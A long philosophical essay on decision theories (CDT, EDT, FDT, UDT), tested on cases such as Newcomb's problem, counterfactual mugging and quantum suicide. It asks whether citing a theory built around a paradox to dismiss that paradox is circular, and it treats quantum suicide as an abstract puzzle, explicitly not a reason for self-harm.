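# Testing decision theories on paradox cases, and when the test is circular

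## Decision theories, paradox cases and the worry about circular reasoning

A decision theory is a rule for identifying the rational option, given an agent's beliefs and values. Under most decision theories, this is the option with the highest total when the value of each possible outcome is weighted by its probability and added up. Philosophers disagree about what "probability" should mean here, which has produced rival theories. The four discussed below are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT).

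Rival decision theories mostly recommend the same choices in ordinary life. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Philosophers therefore turn to cases that nobody is likely to meet. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box, but only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. In Sleeping Beauty, a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking, and has to judge how likely heads is. In quantum suicide, an agent survives only in some branches of a quantum event. Philosophers count good advice in such cases as evidence for a theory and bad advice as evidence against it. But several of the theories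 were developed from these same cases, so using one of them to dismiss a paradox may be circular.

### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

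The student might instead have reasoned that she does better without studying whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8), so she should not study. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, and it fails here because studying raises the chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world are independent of the act. But "independent" can mean that the act has no causal influence on the state or that it is no evidence about the state, and CDT and EDT disagree about which sense matters. As Schwarz remarks, each camp accuses the other of a mistake much like the student's.

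### How EDT, CDT and FDT choose

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a case in which the theories recommend different choices. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two know that they reason alike, and neither can influence the other.

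EDT is the rule to choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most to be expected. Its formula is

V(A) = Σ P(outcome | A)·U(outcome),

where U is utility and P(outcome | A) is the probability of the outcome on the supposition that the agent in fact does A. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work, sums EDT up as choosing "the most auspicious action". For the twins the sums are short. If the agent cooperates, her twin almost surely does too, so V(cooperate) is about $1,000,000. V(defect) is about $1,000. An agent who follows EDT cooperates.

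CDT is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It keeps the formula and changes the probability:

C(A) = Σ P(outcome | do(A))·U(outcome).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act by hand, updating whatever the act causes and leaving everything else as it was. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who learned that she had picked up the $1 would suspect a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for single dollar bills. But if she *were* to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. CDT uses the second kind of supposition. The motive, as Paul Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not just at evidence of one. In the twin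 case, let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent's choice does not affect p, so cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who follows CDT therefore defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

FDT is the rule to choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its formula resembles CDT's, but the "do" moves:

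F(A) = Σ P(outcome | do(my decision procedure outputs A))·U(outcome).

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, though neither causes the other to show it. To imagine the sum coming out differently, an agent has to imagine both displays changing. Similarly, when the FDT agent imagines defecting, she imagines her twin defecting too, so she cooperates. She ignores looser correlations, such as two calculators both happening to be pink, since painting one green would leave the other pink. The theory has a drawback that its inventors acknowledge. It needs a map of what depends on the output of a mathematical function, and no one has a general method for drawing one, whereas there are established methods for drawing CDT's map of what causes what from observation.

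Yudkowsky and Soares also show that EDT, CDT and FDT assign the same numbers when everything correlated with the act is correlated with it because the act causes it. The student's exam is such a case if studying is correlated with passing only because it helps her pass. A test that distinguishes the theories therefore needs a predictor, a twin or something equally odd.

### Acts, policies and dynamic consistency

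EDT and CDT, as defined above, evaluate single acts by the beliefs the agent holds when choosing. UDT evaluates policies, which are complete plans that map observations to acts ("if I see this, I do that"). Under UDT, the agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before any observation.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. In the usual telling, an agent following EDT or CDT refuses to pay because she knows the coin came up heads, so paying can only lose her money. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the August 2009 post that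 first set out UDT, instead evaluates the choice from before the toss. Suppose the agent begins with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly. A policy of paying leaves her with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves her with $100 either way. Under UDT she therefore pays, even after seeing heads.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

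EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E).

Here f is a policy, E is one way the world might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest total once, then does whatever it prescribes for the input she receives. Dai's first version chose the response to each input separately, which can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless her choice matches what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If she chooses each response separately, she may take the $10 because she expects that she would have taken it had the coin landed the other way. Choosing the whole policy at once gives her $20 however the coin lands.

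An agent is dynamically consistent if she later acts as she would earlier have wanted herself to act. EDT and CDT agents are dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin toss, either would sign a contract to pay if it lands heads, though the CDT agent would sign only before Omega examines her, because after that she regards the prediction as fixed. Once the coin lands heads, both want to be released from the contract.

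The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a more realistic example. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who follows EDT or CDT has nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. An FDT agent gets the lift because she would pay on arrival and can honestly say so.

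Is dynamic consistency a requirement of rationality, though? Yudkowsky and Soares think it is. The correct theory should endorse its own use, they argue, whereas a CDT agent who sees such problems coming has reason to turn herself into something other than a CDT agent. They also report that some causal decision theorists, James Joyce among them, accept the inconsistency as rational. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a reply for that side, with Newcomb's problem as its example: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act that later flows from it is irrational. I find that the reply loses some comfort in counterfactual mugging only

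 if one already ranks policies above acts. On heads, after all, the UDT agent hands over $100 in the full knowledge that nothing will come back.

### Many worlds, branch weight and the Born rule

Some of the paradoxes come from physics. Quantum mechanics predicts many experimental results only as probabilities. For example, a particle may have a one-in-three chance of going left and a two-in-three chance of going right. On the textbook account, only one of these happens. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, both happen, each in its own branch, and the experimenter has a successor in each branch.

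The branches differ in weight, a number that the theory assigns to each branch. The weights add up to one. Lev Vaidman calls this number the measure of existence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002). In the example, the left branch has weight 1/3 and the right branch 2/3. People cannot feel the difference, and the world seems just as solid to someone in a branch of very small weight.

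The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, is the rule of treating these numbers as probabilities. In textbook quantum mechanics it is part of the theory, and experiments support it. In many worlds, every outcome happens, so it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. Vaidman answers with a thought experiment in which an experimenter takes a sleeping pill and sleeps through the measurement, while assistants carry him to room A or room B according to the result. When he wakes, before he opens his eyes, he can sensibly wonder which room he is in. Probability can then apply to his location, but the thought experiment does not determine its value. Vaidman postulates that the experimenter's confidence in an outcome should match the total weight of the branches that contain it. The accompanying rule for action is to care about one's successors in proportion to their branch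 weights. Other physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the Born rule, and Vaidman describes the role of such self-locating beliefs as highly controversial.

The rule for action matters most for decision theory, because a believer in many worlds who follows it gambles, buys insurance and crosses roads much as everyone else does. If she doesn't accept the rule, nothing yet stops her from leaving every branch in which she dies out of her calculation.

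### How a case tests a theory

A test by cases has four parts: a theory, a description of the case, a statement of the agent's values, and a verdict about which option is right. The first three together yield advice, which the philosopher compares with the verdict.

In the twin case, two people reason alike and cannot influence each other, and each wants as much money as possible for herself. According to CDT, each should defect. If a reader judges that cooperating is right, a supporter of EDT or FDT will blame CDT, while CDT's defenders will blame the reader's judgment, because defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. But the reader may have misread the description and imagined that the twins could influence each other. Or she may have felt that cheating one's twin is shabby, in which case her judgment fits an agent who cares about more than her own money.

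Mizrahi explains in *Don't Believe the Hype* that if a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply something false, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not settle which. Copernicus's opponents argued that if the Earth moved, the stars would appear to shift over the year, and no one saw them shift. They were right that no shift was visible, but they wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to see one. Mizrahi is interested in the auxiliary assumption that judging imaginary cases is a good way to find out truths about the subject. He points out that Galileo had to persuade his contemporaries that the telescope was trustworthy before Jupiter's moons could count against Ptolemy, and he thinks philosophers need to give a similar argument for their intuitions.

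Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to take that demand seriously in decision theory. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before she chooses. They argue that leaving the thousand behind in this case is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yet the most common view is that one should take both boxes, while many people feel intuitively that one should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, since one story makes the money vivid, while the other makes death vivid and adds a debt of gratitude.

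Mizrahi considers a reply drawn from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that intuitive content is very strong evidence and doubted that anything could be more conclusive. Mizrahi answers that even the best available method may be a poor one. His argument rules out conclusive refutation, but a mismatch is still evidence against a theory to the degree that the description, the values and the verdict have independent support.

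### The worry about circular reasoning

Halfwit and Vladimir_Nesov, in *Quantum Immortality*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, define quantum immortality as the claim that, given many worlds and a certain view of personal identity, one should expect one's experience to continue indefinitely. Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, a separate essay, build a paradox on the idea and list ignoring it as one way out, though they find that way unsatisfactory. A decision theory on which the idea makes no difference would seem to make ignoring it respectable. The worry is that the respectability is borrowed:

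1. Theorists designed theory T to avoid paradox P.
2. According to T, agents can ignore P.
3. So P needs no further answer.

As it stands, the argument has a gap, because step 3 follows from step 2 only if T is correct, and step 1 gives no reason to think so. If someone who argues this way believes T only because it disposes of P, she has assumed that P should be disposed of, and her reasoning is circular. If she has other reasons for believing T, step 1 only describes how she came to her view and doesn't support the conclusion.

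So the complaint that a theory was "designed to avoid the paradox" has two readings. The first is that P inspired T, a historical claim that letters, dates and recollections can settle. There is direct evidence of this for UDT. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes "Quantum Immortality/Suicide", along with Sleeping Beauty, Newcomb's problem and several others. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai names anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact of one's own existence or location, as the original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. But such histories are common, and if they disqualified a theory, hardly any in the field would be left to test. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces an early formulation of CDT to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker proposed how to reconcile the principles that clash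 in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present FDT as a solution to the counterexamples facing both EDT and CDT.

On the other reading, T's handling of P is the only thing that supports T. This is a claim about justification, and we can check it by setting aside the verdict on P and seeing what support remains. For instance, the argument for UDT from counterfactual mugging involves a coin and some money, with no deaths or branching worlds, so it would keep whatever force it has if quantum immortality turned out to be true.

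Support can also be circular without any suspicious history. Some causal decision theorists say that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer because the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this may explain why a theory already known to be flawed does well in an isolated case. But they object that using this explanation by itself against a new theory begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational.

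## Quantum suicide: the argument and what each decision theory advises

If the many-worlds interpretation is true, an agent in the quantum suicide case is sure to have a living successor in some branch. Some authors infer that she should expect to find herself in that branch, and a few have wondered whether she could make money from this.

The case is an abstract puzzle about probability and value, and it gives no one a reason for self-harm. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, takes the idea more seriously than most and calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because if it were true, death would be no escape from suffering. He urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. People who reject the idea reach the same practical conclusion because they consider dying in branches with nine-tenths of the weight as bad as a nine-in-ten chance of dying.

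### The argument step by step

Turchin thinks Hugh Everett was probably the first to see the argument, though Everett never stated it publicly. He credits the thought experiment itself to Hans Moravec (1988), Bruno Marchal (1991) and Euan Squires (1994), and its popularity to the physicist Max Tegmark (1998). Squires may have been the earliest of them, since his book first came out in 1986. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, summarizes Squires's version. If there is no life after death, nobody can observe her own instant death. The only thing left for her to observe is survival, so from her point of view survival has a probability of 1. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

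1. Every possible outcome of the event happens, each in its own branch.
2. In at least one branch the agent survives. In the others she dies at once, before she can notice anything.
3. The survivor is a continuation of the agent, just as people normally are of their earlier selves.
4. The agent has no experiences in the branches where she is dead.
5. In forming expectations about her future, she should count only the branches in which she has experiences.
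6. So she should be certain of surviving.

Whether a survivor in another branch is the agent depends on the theory of personal identity. The fifth step, the instruction to count only branches with experiences in them, matters most for decision theory. The fact that the dead experience nothing does not justify this step, because it is also true in a single world, where nobody concludes that a person facing a 90% risk of death should be certain of living. The philosopher David Wallace, who defends many worlds, makes roughly this objection. O'Brien replies that in a single world there may be no survivor, whereas in many worlds there is sure to be one. That difference is real, but it establishes only that a survivor exists, not how much of her expectation the agent should give to the survivor's branch.

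The argument so far yields a prediction about one event. Quantum immortality extends that prediction to every danger a person will ever face, which takes further premises. Turchin formally defines it as the claim that every moment of a person's experience is followed by at least one later moment. Christian Szegedy proposes a gambling game based on quantum suicide in his LessWrong post *Quantum Russian Roulette*, but he rejects quantum immortality. He points out that each rescue might extend a person's life by less than the one before, so infinitely many rescues could still add up to a finite life.

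The argument for choosing quantum suicide needs a premise about what the agent values, that only her own future experiences matter to her choice. She could accept the prediction that she will always experience surviving and still refuse to gamble because she cares about the people who would mourn her. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, rejects both quantum suicide and quantum immortality. He treats quantum immortality as the quantum suicide fallacy with some unlikely assumptions added.

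In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Tegmark (1998) presented quantum suicide as the only experiment he could think of that could distinguish many worlds from interpretations on which only one outcome happens. Suppose an experimenter survives ten events, each with a 50% chance of killing her. If there is only one world, her chance of surviving was 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so Tegmark says she can rule out single-outcome interpretations with about 99.9% confidence. She cannot convince anyone else, though. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) distinguishes the claim that the experiment can tell the interpretations apart from the claim that survival is evidence for many worlds for the experimenter herself. Philosophers dispute the second claim, but an agent deciding whether to take part has not yet survived anything, so she has no such evidence to use.

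Turchin gives two conditions for this kind of immortality and, unusually, treats one of them as a matter of action rather than prediction. The first condition is factual and requires the universe to contain enough copies or branches of each person. The second, which he calls decision-theoretic, is that the survival of an exact copy is enough for one's own survival. He explains this to mean that someone who learns the first condition holds should act as if she were immortal, provided that her preferences center on herself. If he is right, quantum immortality is partly a claim about how to choose, so a decision theory that rejects that claim is not a neutral test of quantum immortality.

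### The lottery

Turchin also gives a numerical example, in which an agent holds a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning $1,000 and survives only in the branches where the ticket wins. If she counts every branch by its weight and assigns no disutility to death, the ticket is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100. It would be worth the same in a single world, and Turchin reports V. Kosoy's suggestion that quantum immortality should not change anyone's choices once expected utilities are calculated correctly. But if the agent conditions on survival, she has won in every remaining branch, so the ticket is worth $1,000.

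The $100 figure already flatters the game, because it puts a price on the money and none on the life. Let L be the value to her, in dollars, of staying alive with what she now has, and let death be worth 0. Declining is then worth L, and playing is worth 0.1(L + 1,000). Playing is better only if

0.1(L + 1,000) > L,

which means 0.9L < 100, so L must be below about $111. People value their lives at vastly more than that, and the weighted sum comes out against playing by a huge margin.

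*Quantum suicide what worlds count* (Kaufman, 2012) compares the lottery with a version without the killing, in which the loser goes home without the money. The comparison helps show what conditioning on survival does. For Turchin's ticket, the harmless version is worth 0.1(L + 1,000) + 0.9L = L + 100.

| Treatment of the branches where she is dead | No ticket | Harmless ticket | Deadly ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
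| Counted at 0, with no value on being alive | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Counted at 0, with being alive worth L | L | L + 100 | 0.1L + 100 |
| Left out altogether | L | L + 100 | L + 1,000 |

In the last row, the threat of death adds $900 to the value of the ticket. Yet the two tickets give the same result in the branches where they win, and in the others the harmless ticket leaves her alive. The deadly ticket scores higher only because the average excludes its losing branches, where she dies. Kaufman says the choice between the two lotteries should depend almost entirely on whether one would rather be dead than alive after losing the money. He traces the mistake to the idea that only worlds one survives to experience count, and compares it to judging a population by its average welfare instead of its total.

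Leaving out the empty branches also has a drawback for the gambler, because it gives more weight to every small risk of surviving in a bad state. In a longer version of his paper, Turchin considers a game with a 0.9 chance of non-existence, a 0.09 chance of winning $1,000 and a 0.01 chance of an injury as bad as losing $100,000. He ignores the non-existence and adds up the rest: 90 − 1,000 = −910. Strict conditioning would also divide by the 0.1 chance of being alive, which makes each remaining outcome count ten times as much and gives −9,100. The agent should refuse the game under either calculation.

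### Selfish and world-directed values

In another of Turchin's examples, a mother needs $1,000 to pay for a cure for her child. If she plays the deadly lottery, the child has neither the cure nor a mother in nine-tenths of the worlds. She cares what happens in those worlds even though she is not in them, and Turchin calls values like hers "world-caring". He thinks most of the values that humans evolved are world-caring, because evolution favors those with descendants in the largest share of worlds. He contrasts her with a person who cares only about what he might feel and could therefore ignore any world in which he feels nothing.

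A selfish person could "ignore" the worlds without him in two ways. He might give them the value 0, since they contain no pleasure or pain of his. He would then decline to play, because dying would deprive him of all the future experiences that make up L. He plays only if he instead leaves those worlds out of the calculation, so that their weight passes to the worlds where he is alive. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't lead him to play, just as it doesn't make someone in a single world indifferent to dying.

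O'Brien thinks quantum immortality is harder to reject than most of its critics suppose. On the view he defends, branches of oblivion are explicitly left out of the calculation, not given a utility of zero. He compares this to someone wondering what sort of home she could provide if she had a child. Futures in which she has no child are irrelevant to that question, so she sets them aside without scoring them. The comparison is fair for that question, but knowing what home she could provide does not settle whether she should have the child, and the childless futures matter to that decision. An agent deciding whether to play can likewise reasonably ask what she will experience in the branches where she survives, but she also has to decide how far to reduce the weight of those branches.

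O'Brien limits his rule to utility that comes from personal experience. He is responding to the philosopher David Papineau, who pointed out that it isn't irrational to worry about what will happen to your garden after you die. So even on O'Brien's version, the mother's concern for her child still counts fully in the sum.

Standard decision theory does not require the agent to survive. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines making a choice that will affect a group of children, where all he cares about is their total happiness. If he then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, his calculation stays the same. He argues that the only "I" who matters in the theory is the one who exists at the time of the decision. That person can have preferences about futures he will never see. O'Brien would reply that this describes how to calculate once the set of outcomes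 is fixed, whereas the dispute is over whether oblivion belongs in the set. O'Brien says much the same about attempts to prove that branch weights must guide choice.

### What agents following EDT, CDT and UDT do

Turchin matches these two kinds of values with two decision theories. CDT, he writes, cares about worlds and EDT about experiences, so that EDT seems to favor playing: a player can only ever experience not being killed. EDT's formula does not support this, because the only condition in it is the act. If the agent supposes that she will play, she gives a probability of 0.1 to being alive with the prize and 0.9 to being dead. With death at 0,

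V(play) = 0.1(L + 1,000) and V(decline) = L,

so she declines, as before, unless L is below about $111.

An EDT agent would reach Turchin's result only if she also conditioned on survival, using P(outcome | play and I survive). EDT doesn't require this, because when she chooses, she doesn't know that she will survive, and survival is not one of her options. The idea might arise because every living player has won, so a survey of them would make playing look like excellent evidence of winning. An EDT agent who knows that the survey leaves out the players who died will correct for this.

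CDT and FDT agents get the same numbers, because playing is correlated with death only by causing it. But if a CDT agent leaves out the branches where she is dead and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, she values playing at L + 1,000 and plays. In this case, the advice depends only on which outcomes the agent counts, not on whether she considers evidence or causes.

UDT looks more promising as a way of blocking the argument, whatever part the puzzle played in its development. An agent following it never reasons "I am alive, so the ticket must have won", so she never ignores the losing branches for that reason. Her values can still lead her to ignore them, because UDT finds the best policy for a given set of values but doesn't supply the values. McAllister's formula assigns utility to E, a complete possible history of the world. If many worlds is true, a single E contains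 every branch of the lottery, and U(E) is one number covering them all. An agent who adds up her branches by weight assigns the policy of playing a utility of 0.1(L + 1,000) and declines. If she averages over only the branches in which she is alive, she assigns it L + 1,000 and plays.

Turchin gives a different argument for rejecting the lottery under UDT. If everybody kept playing, the world would soon be empty and money would lose its value. With eight billion players and a 0.1 chance of surviving each round, about one person would be left in a typical branch after ten rounds. This argument works only if other people reason as the agent does, so that her policy is also theirs, and if she minds living in a deserted world. It gives no reason to refuse to an agent who ignores the branches without her and is content with solitude and worthless money.

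The argument can be made with EDT as well as UDT. An EDT agent cooperates with a twin who reasons as she does, although Turchin writes that CDT and EDT both recommend defecting in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, if she regards her own playing as evidence that others like her will play, she can also take the empty world into account.

Agents following any of these theories refuse the lottery if they count death as an outcome and value their lives in the ordinary way. They accept it if they leave death out and care only about themselves. A philosopher who cites CDT or UDT to dismiss quantum suicide has therefore already decided to count the branches where the agent is dead. The worry about circular reasoning applies here because the case for the dismissal depends on the reasons for counting those branches.

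### Szegedy's game

The same issue came up throughout the LessWrong debate over Szegedy's post. In his game, sixteen players each stake $50,000. A quantum event selects one player to live and take the pot, and the other fifteen die without learning the result. Each player wins in some branch, so Szegedy reasoned that each will experience only ending up $750,000 richer.

Without the deaths, the game is a fair lottery: 1/16 × 750,000 − 15/16 × 50,000 = 0. One participant in the discussion remarked that a player gains no expected utility and merely redistributes it among his future selves. With the deaths included, playing beats declining only if (1/16)(L + 750,000) > L, or L < 50,000. But L includes the $50,000 stake that the player keeps by declining, so playing is better only for someone who assigns a negative value to everything else in his life.

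Vladimir Nesov objected that the argument doesn't depend on many worlds. He proposed replacing the quantum event with a "logical coin", such as a digit of pi that none of the players knows. The players are just as uncertain, but the digit is the same in every branch, so the losers die in all of them. The expected utility calculation is the same in both versions, with possible worlds in place of actual ones. People approve of the quantum version because "everyone survives in one of the worlds", but Nesov pointed out that no term in the calculation corresponds to that sentiment.

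In *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to Szegedy, SforSingularity tries to explain where the sentiment comes from. People picture the future as a tree and assume that they will experience exactly one path through it, and that the people on the other paths are in effect strangers who look like them. If all the other paths end in death, they must experience the branch with the prize. This reasoning fails with a logical coin because a losing player has no living path to follow. SforSingularity thinks it is a mistake to assume a single path, since physics allows the process that produces a sense of "I" to be duplicated, with no difference between the copies.

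Szegedy's answer to Nesov is that a player can give a large negative value to dying in every branch, an outcome that the quantum game avoids and the logical coin does not. This preference is coherent, and Turchin describes similar values that depend on there being at least one world of a certain kind. But to make the game attractive, Szegedy also needs death in only some branches to have almost no negative value. Few people would want a surgeon to treat their chances of survival this way. It implies that a player who has cut his total weight to a millionth by repeated play has lost nothing important, but that losing the last millionth would be a catastrophe.

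Others in the wider LessWrong debate answered that utility applies to whole worlds, not only to experiences. People have preferences about their families, strangers and what happens after they die, and a calculation that covers only the player's later states of mind leaves most of this out. The usual notion of utility can therefore include the branches where the player is dead. This does not prove that everyone must care about those branches, and some who gave this answer conceded that a preference for quantum roulette would be crazy but not inconsistent.

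The rule "count only the branches where I am alive" is also open to a charge of inconsistency, as a variant of the game suggested by a participant called Jack shows. In the variant, the losers wake, learn that they have lost, and only then die. Before the draw, a player who counts the branches where he will be alive to hear the result should give a probability of 15/16 to waking to bad news. If he counts only the branches where he will be alive the next day, the probability is 0, because he has won in all of them. No single set of probabilities can include both answers, so the rule gives no definite advice until it specifies when the player must be alive.

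The problem remains if we use the later date. Before the draw, the player would give nothing to have the deaths cancelled, but once he hears that he has lost, he would give everything he owns. He is dynamically inconsistent in the same sense as an agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, though far more is at stake.

### Gaining measure by forgetting

The obvious objection to playing is that it shrinks the agent's measure, the total weight of the branches in which she exists. Turchin replies that if measure is what matters, there are much easier ways to increase it than staying alive.

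Turchin imagines two women, both called Alice, whose memories are identical except that one remembers her first cup as green and the other as yellow. Late in life both forget the color, which makes their minds exactly alike, and Turchin concludes that they have become one person with twice the measure. Each further bit forgotten doubles the measure, so forgetting one kilobit multiplies it by about 2 to the power 1,000, or roughly 10^300. That is enough to make up for a thousand rounds of a game with a one-half chance of death in each round. An agent who multiplies each benefit by her measure would then prefer $100 after forgetting a little to any fortune before it. Turchin considers this absurd and concludes that weighting by measure is not a safe way to rule out quantum immortality.

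The argument assumes that two minds with the same contents are the same person, even if they have never had any connection. It also assumes that for every combination of the thousand forgotten bits, there is someone whose memories differ from the agent's only in those bits, and that these people are all equally common. This second assumption might hold in a universe so large that near-copies of everyone arise by chance in distant regions. Turchin himself says that the argument seems to work only for copies of that kind, which have no causal connection with each other, and that it is unclear whether timelines merge in the same way under many worlds.

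The many-worlds interpretation gives a particular reason for doubt, because a branch's weight passes to its successors and does not increase when a person inside the branch remembers or forgets something. If her measure grows when she forgets something, that is because more branches now contain someone who counts as her.

Turchin considers three responses. First, the agent could compare only the outcomes in which she is alive, which amounts to accepting quantum immortality. Second, she could accept that forgetting changes her share of the world, so that a patient might meditate until she no longer remembers her rare disease and then probably wake up without it. Turchin finds this more absurd than quantum immortality. Third, the agent could give up the idea of separate persons, although most human preferences, such as wanting a cake, assume a particular person who will benefit.

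A fourth option is to weight *worlds* by their measure instead of asking how much of the total belongs to oneself. Before the two Alices forgot their cups, each lived in a region or branch with a certain weight. Afterwards there are still two women, and the weights are the same. An agent who adds up what happens in each place, using the values she has when she chooses, therefore finds that forgetting has gained her nothing. The mother in Turchin's example already reasons this way, because she counts the share of worlds in which her child gets the cure.

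## Updateless decision theory: was it built to block quantum immortality?

Anyone who cites UDT to dismiss quantum suicide needs a reason to count the branches in which the agent is dead. UDT can't supply that reason if Wei Dai designed the theory to count them. A defender of quantum immortality has accused him of this, and Dai posted enough while developing the theory for readers to check the accusation.

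### The charge and the reply

The dispute took place in the discussion under Miller and Turchin's essay. In the essay's central thought experiment, an agent guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep. Someone then tosses seven quantum coins and kills her in her sleep unless her guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. Her guess had a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins had a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads, so if she wakes, she should conclude that she probably guessed correctly. But if she believes in quantum immortality, she is certain before she falls asleep that she will wake. It seems to follow that she can already be confident of her guess then, which is absurd.

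A skeptic in the discussion asked what it would mean for quantum immortality to be true. If many worlds is true, versions of a person exist in many branches, and the skeptic saw no further fact to discover. The remaining question is how to weigh the consequences of an act across those versions, which is a question for decision theory.

The defender answered that quantum immortality is a claim about what a person will observe. Two people can agree about which copies exist and still disagree about quantum immortality, because one of them may insist that a surviving copy would be somebody else. The next objection was that we should distrust any decision theory designed specifically to prevent such paradoxes, because the reasoning is circular. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter makes this objection to UDT by name. The commenter says that anyone who denies quantum immortality must accept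 a finite universe without many worlds, a soul-like identity that no copy could share, or a variant of UDT made for the purpose, and calls the last option rather circular.

The skeptic replied that no decision theory includes the claim that quantum immortality is false. People can apply the theory without ever considering quantum immortality, just as they can design a chip without considering the taste of good cheese, even though the taste is real.

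This reply is better than it may look because it replaces a claim about the world with a claim about an algorithm, which we can check by reading the algorithm. But a prediction can be correct even if no decision depends on it. The defender made this point by distinguishing quantum suicide, which is an act, from quantum immortality, which is a forecast of future observations, to which decision theories apply less. So the most UDT could do is make the forecast irrelevant to decisions.

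The skeptic also argued that a decision theory has to work for any values. A theory that assumes particular values is a moral theory, and the advice to make money from quantum immortality assumes that a person doesn't mind being absent from most branches. The defender wasn't persuaded, because people do care about existing, independently of their other wants.

### How the 2009 proposal works

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, has access to its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output Y. Dai works out how S should choose Y as follows.

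1. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y, and the rest of its run unfolds accordingly. The same holds for a program that calls some other subroutine whose output logically must match that of S. An accurate predictor's model of S is a subroutine of this kind.
2. The physical universe can be regarded as a program with S embedded in it, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how that program runs.
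3. S doesn't know which program the universe is. Its designer therefore gives it a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on that it cares about, with a utility function over their runs E1, E2, E3 and so on, taken together.
4. For each possible output Y, S estimates how the programs would run if it returned Y. It cannot work out every consequence, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities, P_Y.
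5. S returns the Y with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …)·U(E1, E2, …).

McAllister's formula has the same shape, with a whole policy in place of the single output Y.

S doesn't update at any step in the list. An ordinary agent who sees a coin land heads updates by setting the probability of tails to zero and scaling up the rest. S may find that some programs never call it with input X and don't otherwise depend on its output. It can skip those programs because its choice doesn't affect them, but it doesn't change their probabilities.

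This is why S pays in counterfactual mugging, which Dai writes as a few lines of code. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads". On tails, it calls a predictor that works out what S would do on heads. The tails run never gives S the input "heads", but its outcome depends on how S responds to that input, so S has to count that run when it chooses. Paying therefore beats refusing by 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average.

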